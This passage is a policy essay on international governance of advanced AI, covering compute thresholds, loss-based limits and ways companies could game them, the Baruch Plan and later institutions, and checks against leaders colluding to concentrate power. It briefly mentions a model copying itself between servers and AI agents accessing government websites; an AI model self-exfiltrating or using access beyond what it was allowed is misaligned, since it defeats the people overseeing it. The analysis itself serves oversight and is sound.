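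Kaplan's figures weaken the case for a threshold of 10^26 much more than the case for the draft superintelligence treaty, whose ceiling is a hundred times lower. The figures also describe only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. Vladimir Nesov made this point in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), and guessed that a model on the level of Claude Fable 5 would still take around 10^26 operations even with the latest methods. If the dangerous abilities appear only above that level, developing them would still require computation on a scale large enough to monitor.

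How long a fixed compute threshold covers models of a given ability depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. If training a model takes C operations today and efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, training one with the same ability takes C / g^t operations after t years. That number falls below a threshold of T operations after log(C/T) / log(g) years. The table starts with a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

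| Fixed threshold | Time to fall below it if efficiency rises sixfold a year | Time if it rises threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 10^24 | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 10^22 | 5.1 years | 8.4 years |

Scher and colleagues used the threefold rate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of a tenfold gain every two years, which is almost the same rate. At the sixfold rate, the 10^25 threshold would stop covering today's 10^26 model in about 15 months, less time than many treaties take to enter into force.

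The body could lower its threshold every year, but to keep covering that model, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. By then, the largest cluster the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, 16 H100 chips, could do the necessary training in about 11 months. A year later, it would need less than two months. The agency would therefore have to monitor universities and small offices as well as the few companies it began with, and critics would be right to say that its powers had grown.

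These numbers hold only if progress continues at the same speed under the agreement. The draft treaty would forbid most research on better algorithms to slow that progress. If the ban cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, the compute needed to train today's 10^26 model would take about 11 years to fall below 10^24. The operators of a small cluster might also lack the memory, data or know-how to use a method that works on a large one. But an agency can count chips much more reliably than it can stop research, so the treaty's duration depends on the research ban, its hardest part to enforce.

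AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes almost the opposite policy on research. Its "Plan A" would delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research, and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Countries would keep one another's computing power vulnerable to destruction. According to backslashN, the plan assumes that publication would be safe because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use the results. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that assumption. Another participant in the discussion concluded that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause couldn't last as long.

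### Measuring something other than training runs

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit would still apply even if someone trained the same model with fewer chips. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's measure of this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years.

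Kaplan shared Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but he points out that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. A company could stay within the limit while using reinforcement learning to make its models much better at research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that more reinforcement learning might be enough to turn existing models into a superhuman AI researcher.

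Larsen and colleagues also show how a company could cheat. A model that never produced the letter Z would look infinitely bad on the standard measure but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would probably notice that trick if they could read the training code and data, but they might miss a subtler one. The limit would also encourage companies to stockpile better algorithms they weren't allowed to use. If one company broke the agreement, or a spy stole the algorithms, much of the delay could disappear quickly. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit as a start, preferably with limits on algorithmic progress too.

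Inspectors would probably do better to track a company's total research computing than any single training run. Researchers use much of a company's computing power to test ideas, and those experiments can matter even if the final training run is small. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

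In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten. If research computing also grows tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. If an agreement freezes research computing, progress becomes only about 3.5 times as fast. A freeze would therefore slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. Inspectors would also have to distinguish research from customer service, and the chips may be doing very similar work in both cases.

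No single measurement seems reliable enough to define a dangerous model. A compute threshold works better as a trigger for closer inspection, followed by tests of the model and a review of how much research the company is doing. The agency would need technical staff who could revise the limits within months, and member states would have to decide how much of that power to delegate.

### Four kinds of body

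In 2023, Ho and colleagues, who included Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, compared several possible institutions: a commission to build scientific agreement, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. A laboratory could combine the last two. An authority that could order a project to stop would need more power than the standards organisation they described.

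| Body | Powers it needs | What it could do about loss of control | What it could do about concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Gather evidence and publish | Help governments agree on warning signs | Report who holds the most capable systems |
| Standards and inspection agency | Enter sites, count chips, test models and report violations | Catch careless developers | Expose a growing lead or hidden access, if its mandate covers them |
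| Joint laboratory | Own chips and models, hire staff and spend shared money | Study safety with less commercial pressure | Give several countries control of a strong system |
| Treaty authority | Halt projects, cut off chips and punish violators | Stop a dangerous project anywhere | Stop a bid for dominance, but with great power of its own |

A scientific panel is the easiest kind of international body to create, and the UN already has one. Ho and colleagues warn that there is little settled science for such a panel to summarise and that governments may politicise its work. Even if the panel persuades states that a danger exists, it can't assure them that other states have stopped the dangerous work.

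An inspection agency could offer that reassurance, but its standards might go out of date quickly, and some states would have little reason to join. Ho and colleagues judge that only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips clearly help to manage geopolitical risks. Each of the other functions either might help or doesn't apply. This suggests that an institution limited to research and advice would do little about race dynamics, however good its science was.

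Companies might refuse to give safety researchers at a joint laboratory their best models, and recruiting those researchers could weaken safety work inside the companies. A joint laboratory that built frontier AI itself wouldn't depend on the companies' models, but it would be another place where an accident could happen. Existing projects would also continue unless the laboratory's members agreed to close or restrain them.

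The treaty authority is best suited to addressing the risk of losing control of superintelligence, because one unchecked project could be enough to cause a disaster. For concentration of power, a strong inspection agency might be better. Such an agency could expose a president's secret access to a model without itself having the power to take control of the model. But exposure helps only while courts, voters or other governments are still strong enough to act on it.

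### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried to design an authority over a dangerous technology before. In early 1946, a group advising the US State Department, led by David Lilienthal and strongly influenced by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspectors couldn't safely police national atomic industries. A country with its own uranium plants could secretly divert material, and a plant that did this would look much like one that didn't. The group proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium mining and run the dangerous plants itself. Any country that built such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its motives.

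Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed, presented a tougher version to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added guaranteed punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use a Security Council veto to escape it. Once the system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, before any elaborate inspection system was in place. Since only the United States had atomic bombs, it would have given up its advantage first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb project while the United States still had the weapons.

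The veto mattered so much because the United States could usually count on a majority in the UN of 1946. Baruch objected that a veto would let a violator block its own punishment, while the Soviet government saw it as the main protection against an authority that the United States might dominate.

On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The approach could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The commission reported an impasse in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb the following year.

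Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, while the talks were going on. The dispute over who should move first is still relevant to AI. If limits were introduced in stages, with each side giving up something at every step, neither country would have to trust the other completely. Such an exchange could be easier now than in 1946, when the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, because the gap between American and Chinese AI developers is small.

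The dispute over the veto is harder to resolve, and it also applies to the vetoes that the superintelligence treaty gives the United States and China. One compromise would be to let inspectors publish their findings without a vote but keep the veto over punishment. No vote could force a nuclear power to accept punishment anyway, so public findings might be the most valuable thing the body could produce.

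Applying the plan for international ownership to AI would be riskier. There were few uranium plants, and most people never needed one, but hospitals, companies and universities use advanced AI chips. An authority that owned all those chips would control a large part of the world economy.

### Voting and control at the IAEA, CERN and Intelsat

Later institutions were less ambitious than the Baruch Plan. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, CERN runs a shared physics laboratory, and Intelsat ran communications satellites for its member countries.

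| Organisation | Voting | What it controls | Check on the strongest members |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, founded in 1957 | A board of 35 states, usually by simple majority | Inspections, but not national weapons or power stations | Weak, because the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open |
| CERN, founded in 1954 | One vote for each member state | Its own laboratory, whose work is civilian and whose results are public | Richer members pay more but have no extra votes |
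| Intelsat, founded in 1964 | Votes according to each member's investment, later tied to use | A jointly owned satellite network | From 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes |

The IAEA's board can report a violation by majority vote, but punishment depends on the Security Council, where the nuclear powers have vetoes. This is close to the compromise of letting inspectors report violations but not punish them. Inspectors can also miss violations if they visit only the sites a government declares. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and they learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then adopted stronger inspection rules, but each country decides whether to accept them.

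CERN gives its member states equal votes, which would appeal to small countries in an AI project. It also promises to publish its results, which would be dangerous in an AI project if the results included the weights of a powerful model. CERN has never had to stop its members from doing their own physics research, so it offers little guidance on enforcement.

Intelsat is a more realistic model for a country that is far ahead. An American company held about 61 per cent of the original investment and managed the network. Other countries joined because they wanted the service, then used the next round of negotiations to reduce American control, with a cap of 40 per cent. A similar arrangement might persuade an AI leader to share power gradually in return for money and customers. But advanced AI, unlike a communications satellite, might allow the leader to overthrow the other members, so a leader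 that kept 61 per cent for the first few years might never have to accept such a cap.

### Keeping the body in check

A safer authority would divide the jobs that Baruch wanted to combine. One group of officials could count chips and test models, another could set standards, and independent judges could decide whether the evidence justified a halt. This would make it harder for one director to invent a violation and shut down an enemy's project.

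A body with divided powers acts slowly, which is a serious problem if a model is copying itself between servers. Duty officers could have the right to order an emergency halt that expires after a few days unless judges extend it. The mandate should also bar inspectors from reading private conversations or deciding which political opinions an AI may express, since they don't need to do either to examine training runs.

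The voting rule affects accuracy as well as fairness. Suppose each member of a council has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous project and a 20 per cent chance of wrongly condemning a safe one. A council of two that must agree stops 64 per cent of dangerous projects and 4 per cent of safe ones. A council of five that needs three votes stops 94 per cent of dangerous projects and 6 per cent of safe ones. The larger council is much better if its members judge independently, but if three of them always follow the same superpower, that superpower decides alone.

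It would make sense to require fewer votes for a short halt than for an expansion of the body's powers. Otherwise a majority formed during an emergency could permanently rewrite the mandate.

Under METR's arrangement with Anthropic, the company could remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose the removals and to say whether important findings depended on the missing parts. An international agency could make its inspections more transparent by publishing the same information about each one. Citizens still couldn't judge the secret evidence, so elected representatives from several countries would need to see it.

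Rules for leaving a treaty are harder to settle. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty that let members leave easily and keep all their chips would encourage them to do the same. The superintelligence treaty therefore requires a departing country to give up or disable its large clusters. This protects the other members from a sudden race, but a country can't escape an abusive authority without losing much of its AI industry.

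A fixed term would be a better check on the authority. Its strongest powers could expire after, say, five years unless a large majority renewed them. But a halt might then lapse before researchers had solved alignment. The draft has no end date, which avoids that risk but could leave the powers in place for too long.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think it carries less of this risk than the present course. Besides the vetoes and the ban on annexation and regime change, they would support American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance independently, so neither country would have to trust the technical body's findings. These safeguards are useful between the two leading powers, but they offer much less protection to a Brazilian company, or to a Chinese or American citizen threatened by their own government.

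### A deal between leaders

The two leading powers might also stop being rivals. Torges includes a route to extreme concentration that earlier accounts of AI-enabled power grabs left out, in which the leaders of the most powerful states agree to share control. His limit of fewer than 25 people applies to the whole coalition, so a few officials on each side could be enough. Together, the partners may already be stronger than everyone else, unlike a group that controls a single country.

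Suppose two presidents each have an obedient AI system, and neither is confident of winning a race. They agree to let both projects continue under mutual inspection and to stop anyone else from building a rival. Both keep the agreement, and their inspectors find and close hidden projects in other countries. The danger of a rogue AI may fall. But each president then uses AI to police opponents at home, knowing that the other will neither expose this nor help those opponents. People elsewhere can no longer build a system strong enough to resist.

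On paper, this deal could look much like a safety treaty. Both would track chips, restrict other countries and rely on two governments to watch each other. The superintelligence treaty is safer in one important respect, because it would also forbid the two leaders from training more capable models. But the presidents could later agree to remove that limit, and they would already have the means to keep everyone else out.

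An agreement designed to avoid this would prevent a few people from changing the terms privately. National legislatures would have to approve the treaty and any exemption for a government project, and the full text would be public. Inspectors from third countries would work at both leaders' sites and check how capable the models were and who could give them orders. They would keep copies of the access records abroad, where neither president could delete them.

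Giving third countries votes would also make a secret deal harder. If an exemption needed the support of 20 out of 30 governments, and each had to answer to its legislature, the plotters could hardly limit the secret to fewer than 25 people. Scher and colleagues would allow the council to admit states with special leverage over AI development. Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors and the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them, so countries like these could withhold supplies if the two leading powers broke their promises. This protection would weaken if those powers learned to make the same equipment at home.

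Torges considers takeovers by international organisations less likely than the routes he describes. That seems right for an agency without its own AI or army. The more immediate danger is that national leaders would use an international agency to make their own arrangement look legitimate and keep others from challenging it.

### Would governments agree?

A well-designed body is of little use if the main powers won't join it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) attribute the refusals mostly to national interest. The United States can regulate its companies at home and sees no reason to let a treaty constrain them. China can't accept outsiders examining confidential weights and training processes. Many other countries fear losing access to the technology if they press for strict rules.

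China's objection leaves some room for verification that counts chips without inspecting models. That might be enough for an early agreement to report large clusters, but not for the superintelligence treaty, which would give inspectors the code and data for many training runs.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that fast progress may become possible only after an AI crisis, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control of a system. A crisis leaves less time for decisions and makes a veto more damaging to use. They cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to new safety rules, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the Financial Stability Board and tougher banking standards. They also warn that a crisis can lead to a disjointed response, as COVID-19 did.

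These precedents support a modest version of the argument, that a crisis can make governments act even if rivals still don't trust each other. Five months after Chernobyl, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, but didn't create an authority that could close a foreign reactor. The Baruch Plan failed even though the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was a far greater shock.

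Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the SEC, the financial regulator. The White House accord that followed days later still gave no public authority a right to receive reports. Either these incidents weren't serious enough to count as a crisis, or the American government prefers national arrangements even when alarmed.

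Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare treaty texts in advance, agree on unacceptable risks, build tools for shutting models down, and open private channels with rival governments. They would also give AI safety institutes formal powers to use in a crisis, subject to democratic accountability. Most of these measures are modest compared with the damage they might prevent, and none requires the United States and China to resolve all their disputes first.

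The Chatham House paper would leave the hardest questions, including enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until states are ready to bring an agreement into force. Postponing them makes drafting easier, but they divided Baruch and Gromyko, and in a crisis states might have only days to settle them. States could more safely postpone technical details, such as the exact compute threshold.

Waiting until a crisis to improve the rules is a worse strategy for concentration of power than for loss of control. People who lost control of a limited AI system and then recovered could use the experience to write better rules, but after a successful seizure of power, the winners would write the rules.
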